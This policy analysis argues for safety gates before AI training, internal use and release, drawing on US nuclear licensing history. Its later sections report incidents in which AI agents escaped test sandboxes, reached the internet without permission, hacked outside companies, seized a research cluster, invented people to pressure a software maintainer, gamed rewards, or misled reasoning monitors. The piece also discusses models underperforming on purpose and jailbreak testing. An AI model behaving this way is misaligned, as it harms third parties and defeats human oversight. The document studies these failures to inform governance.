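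Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability a model gives the correct next token reaches 50%. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by an employee of the evaluation group METR, who points out that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, has an advantage over FLOP because it falls when training methods improve.

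But companies can't yet compare their scores. Kaplan objected that each company measures on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, they score 1.0 and 0.75. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem.

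Abilities that perplexity doesn't capture are harder to deal with. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss. Kaplan warned that capping only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under the cap. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year of progress would take about 23 months under the cap. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because companies would put more money and talent into post-training.

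An authority could instead limit how fast test scores rise, which would include gains from post-training and tools. For example, it might allow a capability index to rise by up to 10 points every six months. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the pace of progress is hard to define. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, since two years' progress happens in one. Anthropic has revised its definition of such a doubling twice since February, partly to clarify that AI doing much of the research wouldn't cross the threshold if overall progress didn't speed up.

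Any limit on scores also gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. They could put little effort into elicitation, or measure perplexity on code that is unusually hard to predict. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose. The best defence is for outside testers to choose the tests, keep them secret and run them on the developer's actual checkpoints. Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject mentions outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

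In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a broader set of successive capability limits, with developers showing that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the safety check. Until someone settles both, a company could train any model and still claim to respect the limit. An agreement also binds only the companies that join, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that governments will have to change incentives and help with monitoring.

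## When approval comes after the money is spent

A safety limit works only if somebody is willing to refuse a developer that has already paid for the work. US nuclear regulators have faced this problem since the 1950s. They usually reviewed a power plant twice, before construction and again after the owner had spent most of the money.

### Two permits for one plant

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company that wanted to build a nuclear plant first applied for a construction permit, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged the preliminary design. When the plant was nearly finished, the company applied for an operating licence, and the AEC reviewed the final design before the company could load any fuel. Bowen, Ponangi and Burns (2023), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, note that the AEC also had to promote nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission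 (NRC), which does not, replaced it as regulator in 1975 and kept the two-step process in Part 50 of its rules.

In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission required much less certainty for a nuclear plant's construction permit than for its operating licence. To grant the permit, it needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a plant "of the general type proposed" could run at the chosen site without undue risk. An applicant could leave out technical details it didn't yet have if it listed them and said when it would supply them. For the operating licence, the applicant had to show that the plant's final design protected public health and safety.

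The current rule, which FindLaw reproduces, is similar. The applicant describes the main design criteria and the major safety features, and postpones whatever "can reasonably be left for later consideration". Heron's developer would be in the same position if it needed approval in February to train the model and again in September to release it.

### Fermi 1 and the Supreme Court

In January 1956 a group of utilities called the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build Fermi 1, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder reactor, a fairly new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts reported "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The experts also weren't sure the evidence would exist by the time the company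 finished building.

The AEC refused to give Michigan the report, and offered it to the responsible congressional committee only if the committee kept it confidential. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC issued the permit in August by three votes to one.

Three labour unions challenged the permit, and an appeals court agreed that the AEC had to make its full safety finding before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had clearly planned a step-by-step procedure. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve existing problems during construction, so the AEC had good reason to put off its definite finding until it had a final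 design.

The unions feared that the AEC would take the company's enormous investment into account when deciding whether to grant an operating licence. Brennan replied that the AEC had no authority to do so, and that the company had accepted "with its eyes open" the risk of never getting a licence. The nuclear industry had complained about this risk in 1954, but Congress had left the bill unchanged. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

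Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the law required the safety finding before construction. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He thought the agency would also have its own reason to approve the plant, because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had warned in 1954 that there would be considerable pressure to license any plant the AEC had let a company build.

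The AEC later licensed Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked coolant flow and part of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release outside the plant. The accident doesn't prove Douglas right, since nobody knows whether the AEC would have refused the same design before it was built.

### How often regulators refused

The record of other plants is a better test of Douglas's prediction. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* counts 177 construction permits and 132 full-power operating licences under the two-permit system. Owners abandoned many plants as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so the difference of 45 isn't a count of refusals.

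The NRC's licensing boards had refused only two licenses in their history, according to PR Newswire's *Calvert Cliffs-3 Reactor License Denied* (2012), a press release from a campaign group that was a party to the case. The board rejected Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland before construction because a French state company owned the whole project. The other refusal, for Byron in Illinois, lasted nine months. By this count, no board had ever permanently refused to license a finished plant.

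That fits Douglas's prediction, but it has other explanations. An owner that knows the standard will try to meet it, and a regulator that finds a fault can demand a repair instead of refusing. Lochbaum (2014) recalls in *Nuclear Licensing* that companies that had spent billions on a plant might have to pay millions more for changes the NRC wanted before issuing the operating licence. So a count of refusals misses much of what the second review achieved. Drug companies have also spent most of their money by the time they apply to sell a drug, yet about 8% of drugs fail at that stage. Heavy spending doesn't make refusal impossible, although an unused plant is more visible than a failed drug.

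In January 1984 the licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron nuclear plant. In 1982, when the plant was largely built, NRC inspectors had found flaws in how contractors certified the people who checked their work. The inspectors saw no serious construction defects, but unqualified checkers might have missed some. The owner, Commonwealth Edison, started having qualified people recheck a sample of the work, but the board ruled without waiting for the final results.

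An appeal board held that the licensing board had been right to withhold the licence but should have waited for the evidence. According to the appeal decision attached to *Review of ALAB-793* (Fitzgerald, 1985), all the checkers in question met a standard of 95% agreement on measurable items, but a few fell short of 90% when judging welds by eye. Engineers concluded that none of the defects affected safety. The same licensing board approved the plant in October.

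The board had been prepared to reject a very expensive plant, and it changed its mind because of new evidence about the work. This counts against Douglas. But the owner organised the rechecks, and the engineers who judged the defects came from the firm that had designed the plant.

The local utility first proposed to spend $65–75 million on the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. It finished major construction in 1983, and the final cost was $5.6 billion, including about $2 billion for borrowing. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed tests at up to 5% of full power. Even these tests would make the plant radioactive. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996), managers went ahead because they thought a full licence was probable and further delay would only add to the cost.

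Suffolk County had refused to help plan an evacuation, and public opposition grew after the Chernobyl accident. In 1989 the utility agreed with the state never to run the plant commercially and to let the state take it over for one dollar (Lochbaum, 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). Six weeks later the NRC issued a full-power licence anyway.

The NRC licensed Shoreham despite an agreement to close it, but this is weak support for Douglas's view. The agreement was not a finding about safety, so it gave an agency that thought the plant safe no reason to refuse. Shoreham is better evidence that money already spent doesn't always get a plant into operation. The county and state officials who stopped the plant hadn't issued its construction permit, and they answered to voters who faced both the danger and the bill. Customers had to pay about $4.2 billion of the cost over 40 years, while shareholders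 absorbed the $1.4 billion that the state blamed on management. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424.

### The combined licence

In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which lets a company get a single licence to build and operate a plant. The company submits a complete design, and before construction the NRC settles most safety questions and sets the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. After construction, opponents can get a hearing essentially only about whether the plant passes those inspections and tests.

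Utilities wanted the change. GAO's *Reviving the Nuclear Option*, a 1989 study by Congress's audit office, found that executives saw the second permit as a financial risk because it gave the NRC and opponents another chance to intervene after construction. When Congress wrote the combined licence into law in 1992, industry lobbyists called it their biggest victory in Congress since the Three Mile Island accident, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams (2012). Critics saw the change as the loss of a public hearing. But it also answers Douglas's objection, because most of the argument now takes place while a refusal still costs little.

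In exchange, companies lost flexibility. Under the old system, they could reroute pipes or install newer equipment during construction without asking. Under a combined licence, they need an amendment to change anything the NRC has already approved, and opponents can challenge the amendment. Lochbaum notes that the owner of the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia requested more than half a dozen amendments in 2013 alone, including one about how it built the foundation.

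The combined licence didn't make plants affordable either. The NRC has issued 14, and companies later gave up six. By 2024, only two of the licensed reactors, both at Vogtle, had been cleared to operate. Two more, at Summer in South Carolina, already had their licences when the owners abandoned construction in 2017. Some companies that already held licences chose not to build, although American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* blames an inefficient process for the small number of new reactors.

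Developers of new kinds of reactor often don't have the finished design that a combined licence requires, so separate construction permits have come back into use. NRC (2026) announced the third such permit of the year for an advanced reactor. Part 53, a set of rules that became final in March 2026, offers a third route to a licence and also allows a construction permit while some design information is missing.

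Other recent changes aim mainly at speed. In 1957, after the AEC had withheld the experts' report on Fermi 1, Congress required a public hearing for every reactor licence. Bowen and colleagues argued for abolishing this hearing when nobody contests the application, because the documents are now public and the staff finish their review before the hearing. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure from May. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reports that in October the NRC also made it easier for applicants to use test data from government demonstration reactors. This could reduce the pressure of money already spent, because it provides evidence from a working reactor before anyone pays for a commercial one. A quicker construction permit lets the spending start sooner without reducing that pressure.

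### Three ways that spending favours approval

People often call all of this the sunk-cost fallacy, but that is only one of three mechanisms, and they need different remedies.

The sunk-cost fallacy is treating money that has been spent and can't be recovered as a reason to continue. Suppose a finished project cost 6 units to build, and running it would bring 10 units of benefit and 12 of expected harm. Running it would mean a net loss of 2 units, whatever it cost to build. An official who approves it so as not to "waste" the 6 units commits the fallacy. Douglas had in mind something closer to an official who approves it to protect their reputation, because they would look foolish for having issued the first permit.

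Even an owner who makes no mistake has more reason to lobby after construction. Suppose the owner receives the whole benefit of 10 and other people suffer the harm. A refusal before construction costs the owner an expected profit of 4, while a refusal afterwards costs the full 10. The owner can therefore sensibly spend two and a half times as much on lawyers, advertising and political donations to prevent a refusal, even though the project is no safer than before.

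The third mechanism needs no lobbying or mistakes, because a correct cost-benefit calculation leaves out money already spent. A project with a benefit of 10, a cost of 6 and an expected harm of 5 is worth 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 before anyone spends the money, so an authority that weighs costs and benefits should refuse it. After the owner has spent the 6, going ahead is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the same authority should approve it.

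| Expected harm | Value before spending | Value after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | −5 | 1 |
| 12 | −8 | −2 |

Every project with an expected harm between 4 and 10 fails the early review but passes the late one. A developer that understands this has a reason to build before seeking approval. Brennan's assurance that the AEC would ignore the investment doesn't remove that incentive, because ignoring the 6 already spent is what changes the result from −1 to 5.

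A late review can still be useful, because the authority may learn something in the meantime. Suppose the expected harm of 5 comes from a 75% chance of a harm of 1 and a 25% chance of a harm of 17, and the authority can tell which once the project is finished. If it would refuse the dangerous version, starting the project is worth 0.75 × 9 − 6 = 0.75. If it would approve either version, starting is worth −1. So the project is worth starting only if the authority really would refuse the dangerous version.

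### How far this applies to AI

A trained model is a much smaller sunk cost than a reactor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars; Shoreham cost billions in 1980s dollars. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and would bring benefits of $10 billion, or 0.5 and 10 on the scale of the example. Waiting to decide until after training then changes the decision only if the expected harm is between 9.5 and 10. If salaries and failed experiments tripled the cost, the range would start at 8.5, still far narrower than the reactor's range of 4 to 10.

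Holding a model back also costs a developer little, because the weights only take up some disk space and the chips can train or run other models. An idle reactor has no other use, and Shoreham's owner and the state spent $181.5 million on decommissioning the plant alone.

An authority can also often avoid refusing outright. The developer might retrain the model, add a filter or offer it to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In the example, suppose a restricted release would bring a benefit of 7 and an expected harm of 1. Its net value would be 6, compared with 5 for a full release, so the safer option would be the better choice even after the money has been spent. These options protect against the harms of release, but not against theft.

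The pressure is greater when spending on data centres is included. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages about $480 million a day, roughly the price of a training run. Refusing one model leaves the chips free for other work, so these commitments shouldn't much affect a decision about a single release. They matter more for a rule that stops all frontier training for a year or limits how capable the next models may be.

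Leaving chips idle is a real loss because they go out of date. If a company buys $36 billion worth of chips that are useful for five years, it loses about $600 million worth of their useful life each month they stand idle. An official commits the sunk-cost fallacy by counting the chips' purchase price, but not by counting the work they could have done.

Investors' expectations probably matter most. A company that has raised money on the promise of its next model may struggle to raise more if an authority refuses to approve it. The owner then risks losing the whole company, not just the earnings of one product, and will lobby harder as a result. Officials may also worry about lenders, construction jobs and the stock market.

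There is little direct evidence of how strong this pressure is. OpenAI's halt in 2026 lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its promise to pause concerned rivals and regulation. Neither case shows what a government would do if refusing approval threatened to bankrupt a major developer.

### What an authority can do about it

The most useful remedy is to set binding criteria before the developer spends the money. In the example, the project is worth starting only if its expected harm is below 4. If the authority adopts 4 as a fixed ceiling, a project with a harm of 5 fails both reviews, however much the owner has spent. US nuclear law already has a broadly similar standard, since the regulator must find "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before a plant can run. But "adequate" leaves room for judgement, which pressure can influence. A test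 score is harder to reinterpret, so Heron's authority could announce in February that it won't allow a public release if the model solves 50% of the hacking test and outside testers can get past its safeguards.

Under such a ceiling, when the authority refuses a finished project with a harm of 5, it gives up 5 units of value that day. The refusal is worthwhile only because it deters other developers from starting similar projects. Officials will be tempted to make one-off exceptions, so the law should specify who can grant them and require those officials to publish their reasons.

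Fixed criteria also go out of date. Testers may discover a danger that nobody thought of when the criteria were set, and the authority must be able to act on it. The NRC had a similar problem with its certified reactor designs. Under its 1989 rule, it could change a certified design only to make it comply with the rules or to provide adequate protection. The NRC acknowledged that this would block safety improvements beyond that minimum, unless a plant got an exemption. For AI, the criteria should cover results rather than training methods, because engineers change their methods constantly and would otherwise need the equivalent of Vogtle's amendments.

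The early review has to come before most of the spending, and even a small amount spent can change whether the project is worth continuing. If the owner in the example pays the 6 in three instalments of 2, the project is worth −1 before the first payment and 1 after it. Splitting the cost into stages therefore doesn't remove the problem, although it reduces how much a later refusal wastes. The NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) allows some construction work before a permit, which saves time but lets a company spend more before the decision. An AI developer can similarly commit money early by signing a long contract for chips before it applies to train. It could instead negotiate the right to delay or resell its computing time, but the data centre's owner would charge more for that.

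Different people could handle the second review. An official who never approved the training run has no reason to fear being responsible for an expensive model that can't be used. But new reviewers would have to learn the case from the beginning, and few people outside the companies understand frontier models well enough to do that. New reviewers also aren't always necessary. The board at Byron first refused approval, then granted it when the evidence improved. Publishing the experts' doubts early would help too, because officials would find it harder to forget them later.

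Making the developer pay for the harm changes its incentive to start the project. If it had to buy insurance against the expected harm of 5, the project would lose 1, and a sensible developer would never begin. But insurers would have to price a risk that nobody has measured, and the worst harms could exceed what any insurer or developer can pay. Insurance could therefore discourage projects whose dangers are moderate and fairly well understood. For other projects, the authority still has to be willing to refuse a finished model.

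## Before internal use

A gate at release would leave about two months of Heron's internal use uncovered and would never apply to a model the developer keeps to itself. Such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release.

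### The Hugging Face incident by date

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage | Gate that could have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a message for other agents, though each should have worked alone | Reinforcement learning | Before training, if it covered containment |
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet without permission | Reinforcement learning | During the run |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let an evaluation continue | Evaluation | Before internal use, if it covered testing |
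| July 4–8 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt it and resumed testing, and agents got back online | Evaluation | The same, as a condition for restarting |
| July 9–12 | Agents broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face | Evaluation | The same |
| July 13–19 | Agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Evaluation | The same |
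| July 19–21 | OpenAI noticed, began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face and the public | Response | None |

The June alert comes from Axios and the other dates from OpenAI. A requirement to show safety before internal use would have helped only if the law counted evaluation as use, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not writing OpenAI's code or doing other work for the company. A law that exempted research and testing would not have covered the incident.

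An inspection in May might not have prevented it either. OpenAI had tested the barriers around the models, and the agents got past them through flaws that nobody knew about. The missed warnings make a stronger case for a gate. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Within 46 days of the first unauthorised access, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The people who dealt with the July outage didn't understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen. If a rule had suspended testing after any unauthorised internet access until a named person approved a restart, OpenAI would have had to investigate in May, and again before it resumed testing in July.

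OpenAI had also left its usual protections off. In a test built after the incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Automated monitors already read the written reasoning of most of the company's internal coding agents, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but engineers improved those monitors using what they learned from the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

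### Other incidents with unreleased models

The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests in an environment run by Irregular, the security firm. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

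Two of the four incidents involved unreleased models. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the January incident, and an internal research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release caused the other. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

In July Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about newer models because a model had stopped attacking during a test. When Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the same test, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. An authority should be wary of a safety case that relies on a single run in which a model behaved well.

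### Incidents with released models

Anthropic's other two incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are now products, but the failures happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. When researchers edited the record of that test to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

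Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Its model Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July, had broken into another company during a hacking test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular had run this test too. The News quotes the firm as saying that the cause was the fault Anthropic had already reported and that the model hadn't escaped from anything.

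Between July 25 and 28, AI agents in tests run by the UK's AISI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9, by the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

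These figures don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. In some attempts, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in attempts without this fault. A single agent took most of the 19 actions during one long campaign, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

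The conditions were unusual for a customer, but a developer's staff often run models without the filters that customers get. AISI concluded that capable agents used in internal research may cause harm. A developer cleared to release a model should therefore need separate permission to run it internally with its protections removed.

There is less evidence about everyday internal work, and the incidents are milder. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes one at Meta in March 2026, in which an in-house agent posted faulty technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee using it. A colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data without authorization. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude got around restrictions on data or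 submitted forms when it shouldn't have on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effect minimal.

### Faster research, company systems and secret advantages

Another reason to require developers to show safety before internal use, besides the risk of break-ins, is that a new model may be most valuable to its developer for building the next one. Suppose Heron doubles the pace of the company's research. In the two months before release, the researchers would make four months' progress. If an authority ruled on Heron only at release, the developer would already be well into building a more dangerous successor.

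An unreliable model could also pass its faults on to models it helps train. Developers use automated systems to check the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. When Anthropic inspected its real training environments in April, it had to withdraw more than 10% of them for repair. If a model with a tendency to cheat checked such environments, it might let more flaws through. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but requiring developers to show safety only before release wouldn't prevent it.

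Employees also give agents access that no customer has, such as the company's source code and passwords. A company can ban a customer who misuses a model, but an agent inside the network might be able to switch off the monitors or copy the weights. Anthropic's security team concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's access controls weren't built for. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It did this while the agents were already at work, but a gate before internal use would have made the company strengthen its controls first.

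The public doesn't know what an unreleased model can do. A company could use one to find weaknesses in other people's software or to outdo rivals who don't know it exists. The known unreleased models aren't far ahead of the products on sale. Anthropic says its research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. But the gap could widen if companies find it more profitable to use their best models than to sell them.

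Telling the public about a dangerous model could help attackers, so a confidential notice to an authority is probably the best remedy. It would give officials time to warn hospitals or banks. The government would also learn about a powerful tool that other people don't have, so the notice should go to an agency that doesn't carry out hacking operations.

### Objections and replies

A developer can't test a model without running it, so a rule against running untested models would also prevent the testing. A gate can instead let the developer run the model under strict conditions first and expand access as results come in, much as drug companies first try a new drug on a few patients. The conditions have to cover the tests too, because most of the serious incidents happened during tests.

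But strict conditions make tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model that can't download its usual tools may look less capable than it is. AISI now intends to justify internet access each time it allows it. A developer could do the same, starting tests offline and allowing internet access only with monitors that can stop the test at once.

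Some precautions don't make tests less realistic. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test that led to the break-in, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for ways around it. It also wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that there is no access, since that claim may be false.

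Companies also object that a gate would slow their research. OpenAI says its new protections have required a lot of engineering and delayed frontier research, and Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This work and these delays came from repairs after an incident, and a company that prepares in advance may be able to spread them out.

Staff can also keep working with the old version while a new one is reviewed. Suppose a company gives its staff a new version every two weeks, each version makes them 5% more productive than the last, and each review takes a week. Staff would be one version behind half the time, so the company would lose about 2.5% of its output. The loss is larger when a new generation arrives. If Heron would double the pace of research, the developer loses a week of progress, at the old pace, for each week of review. That would matter to a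 developer racing a foreign rival, but the new model's behaviour is also least familiar then.

An authority could limit delays by requiring a full review only for a new generation of models, a large jump in test results or a significant increase in access. Minor updates would need only the developer's own tests.

The objection that outsiders see little is harder to answer. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. After Anthropic answered a first set of questions from members of Congress, the Office of Representative Casar wrote again to ask for the company's rules on when staff must report an incident to leadership and the government. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised similar concerns with Meta about who may authorise weaker safeguards during tests. When OpenAI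 and two independent firms published reports on the Hugging Face incident, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

Companies keep records that an inspector could use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further incidents as severe as the first four. It then agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate for at least eight weeks, and to let employees give METR confidential information. So an outside investigation is practical, though Anthropic allowed this one voluntarily.

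Inspectors shouldn't rely only on what models write. In a later check, Anthropic's monitors that review models' reasoning records missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. AISI discovered its own incident from unusual network traffic, which is harder for a model to explain away. An authority could require developers to keep records of both reasoning and network traffic for every unreleased model.

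### Where testing ends and use begins

If the law regulates use but exempts testing, a developer will be tempted to call everything a test. Purpose is also a poor guide to danger, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The table below separates testing from use in a way that includes purpose but doesn't depend on it. An activity counts as use, and needs permission, if any of its features falls in the right-hand column.

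| Feature | Testing | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Files and accounts made for the test | Any real code, data, account or password |
| Network access | The test team's isolated computers | Any link to other company systems, the internet or people outside the team |
| Number of copies | Up to 1,000, with no way to exchange messages | More than 1,000, or any that share storage |
| Purpose | Measuring or training the model | Producing anything else the company will rely on |

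The limit of 1,000 is a judgement, but it would let a developer run one copy on each of the 898 tasks in the test that OpenAI's agents were taking. The law should count all copies of the same model across the company, so that nobody can split a large operation into many small "tests". Reinforcement learning often runs far more than 1,000 copies, so it would need permission, which the developer could request together with approval for the training run.

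OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in for testing, and didn't intend the agents to have internet access. But the agents could all write to a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, so the evaluation counts as use on two grounds, network access and shared storage. To establish this, an inspector has to check what the computers are connected to rather than what the developer intended. OpenAI would have had to cut the connection or apply for permission.

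Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an easier case. The 24-hour review could count as testing if the model had no access to real systems. But from February 24, internal coding agents running on the model worked on the company's own code, which counts as internal use because of both the agents' permissions and their purpose. A rule that applies before internal use would therefore have required Anthropic to show safety by that date, months earlier than a rule that applies before public release.

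The hardest case concerns people rather than agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations on platforms where contractors give feedback on models. A contractor could have asked for help with a biological weapon, even though the chats were meant to improve the models and gave them little power to act. The chats count as use because people outside the test team could reach the model. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A notification that listed the safeguards might therefore have been enough, and whoever filled it in would at least have had to check whether the filters were on.

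How hard it is to get permission should depend on how the model will be used. A few dozen employees who ask an offline model for advice pose little danger, so the developer could just notify the authority. Approval makes sense before the model gets internet access, can change the company's systems or works on its own successor. To get it, the developer would submit the results of its isolated tests, a report by people who tried to break out of the model's environment, and the name of the person who can shut the model down.

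### What companies do before internal use

Some companies already review models before internal use. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview is the clearest example, though a few dozen significant incidents followed it. A short review is likely to miss rare failures, which appear once employees give the model thousands of tasks. The review should therefore be followed by a small, closely monitored trial before the whole company gets access.

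Anthropic also intervened in Mythos Preview's training that February, discarding three days of reinforcement learning after the model started to game its rewards and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. It could do this because the fault showed up quickly. The company's audits before release gave no warning of the behaviour in its four hacking incidents. Anthropic has since added tests for it, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Such a test could serve as a gate, but the company would have to set a maximum failure rate, and 30% seems far too high for a model with access to real systems.

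Most of Anthropic's other changes restrict what models can reach. By the end of August, its computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, and a new filter could block a model's attempt to escape from a test before it took effect. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations in October.

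OpenAI has gone further and now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, the decisions that went wrong in June and July.

Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, it extended these reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research and development. This covers the danger that a model will speed up the creation of its successors. But the Hugging Face break-in came from an evaluation, and the danger was the model's hacking ability, so a rule limited to large-scale deployment and research ability could miss a similar case.

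At all three companies, the developer's own staff make the decision, as they do in OpenAI's reviews of training runs. They know the model best, and an authority would struggle to decide as quickly. The authority could leave routine reviews to them but reserve the right to examine the evidence before a new generation of models gets access to real systems.

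## Before external release and before publishing weights

By September, Heron's developer has a finished model, working safeguards and a plan for who will get access, and an authority can test all three. At the earlier gates, the authority could assess only an unfinished model or the developer's promises about a future one.

### What testers can examine just before release

Before release, testers can examine the finished model, with all its post-training and the tools customers will use, so they no longer have to allow for later improvements. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for example, reports that Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for hacking.

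Testers should examine Heron without its safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who steals it, or for a customer who gets past the filters. They should also test it with the safeguards on to learn how hard the filters are to get past.

Developers test safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government knew of a narrower jailbreak.

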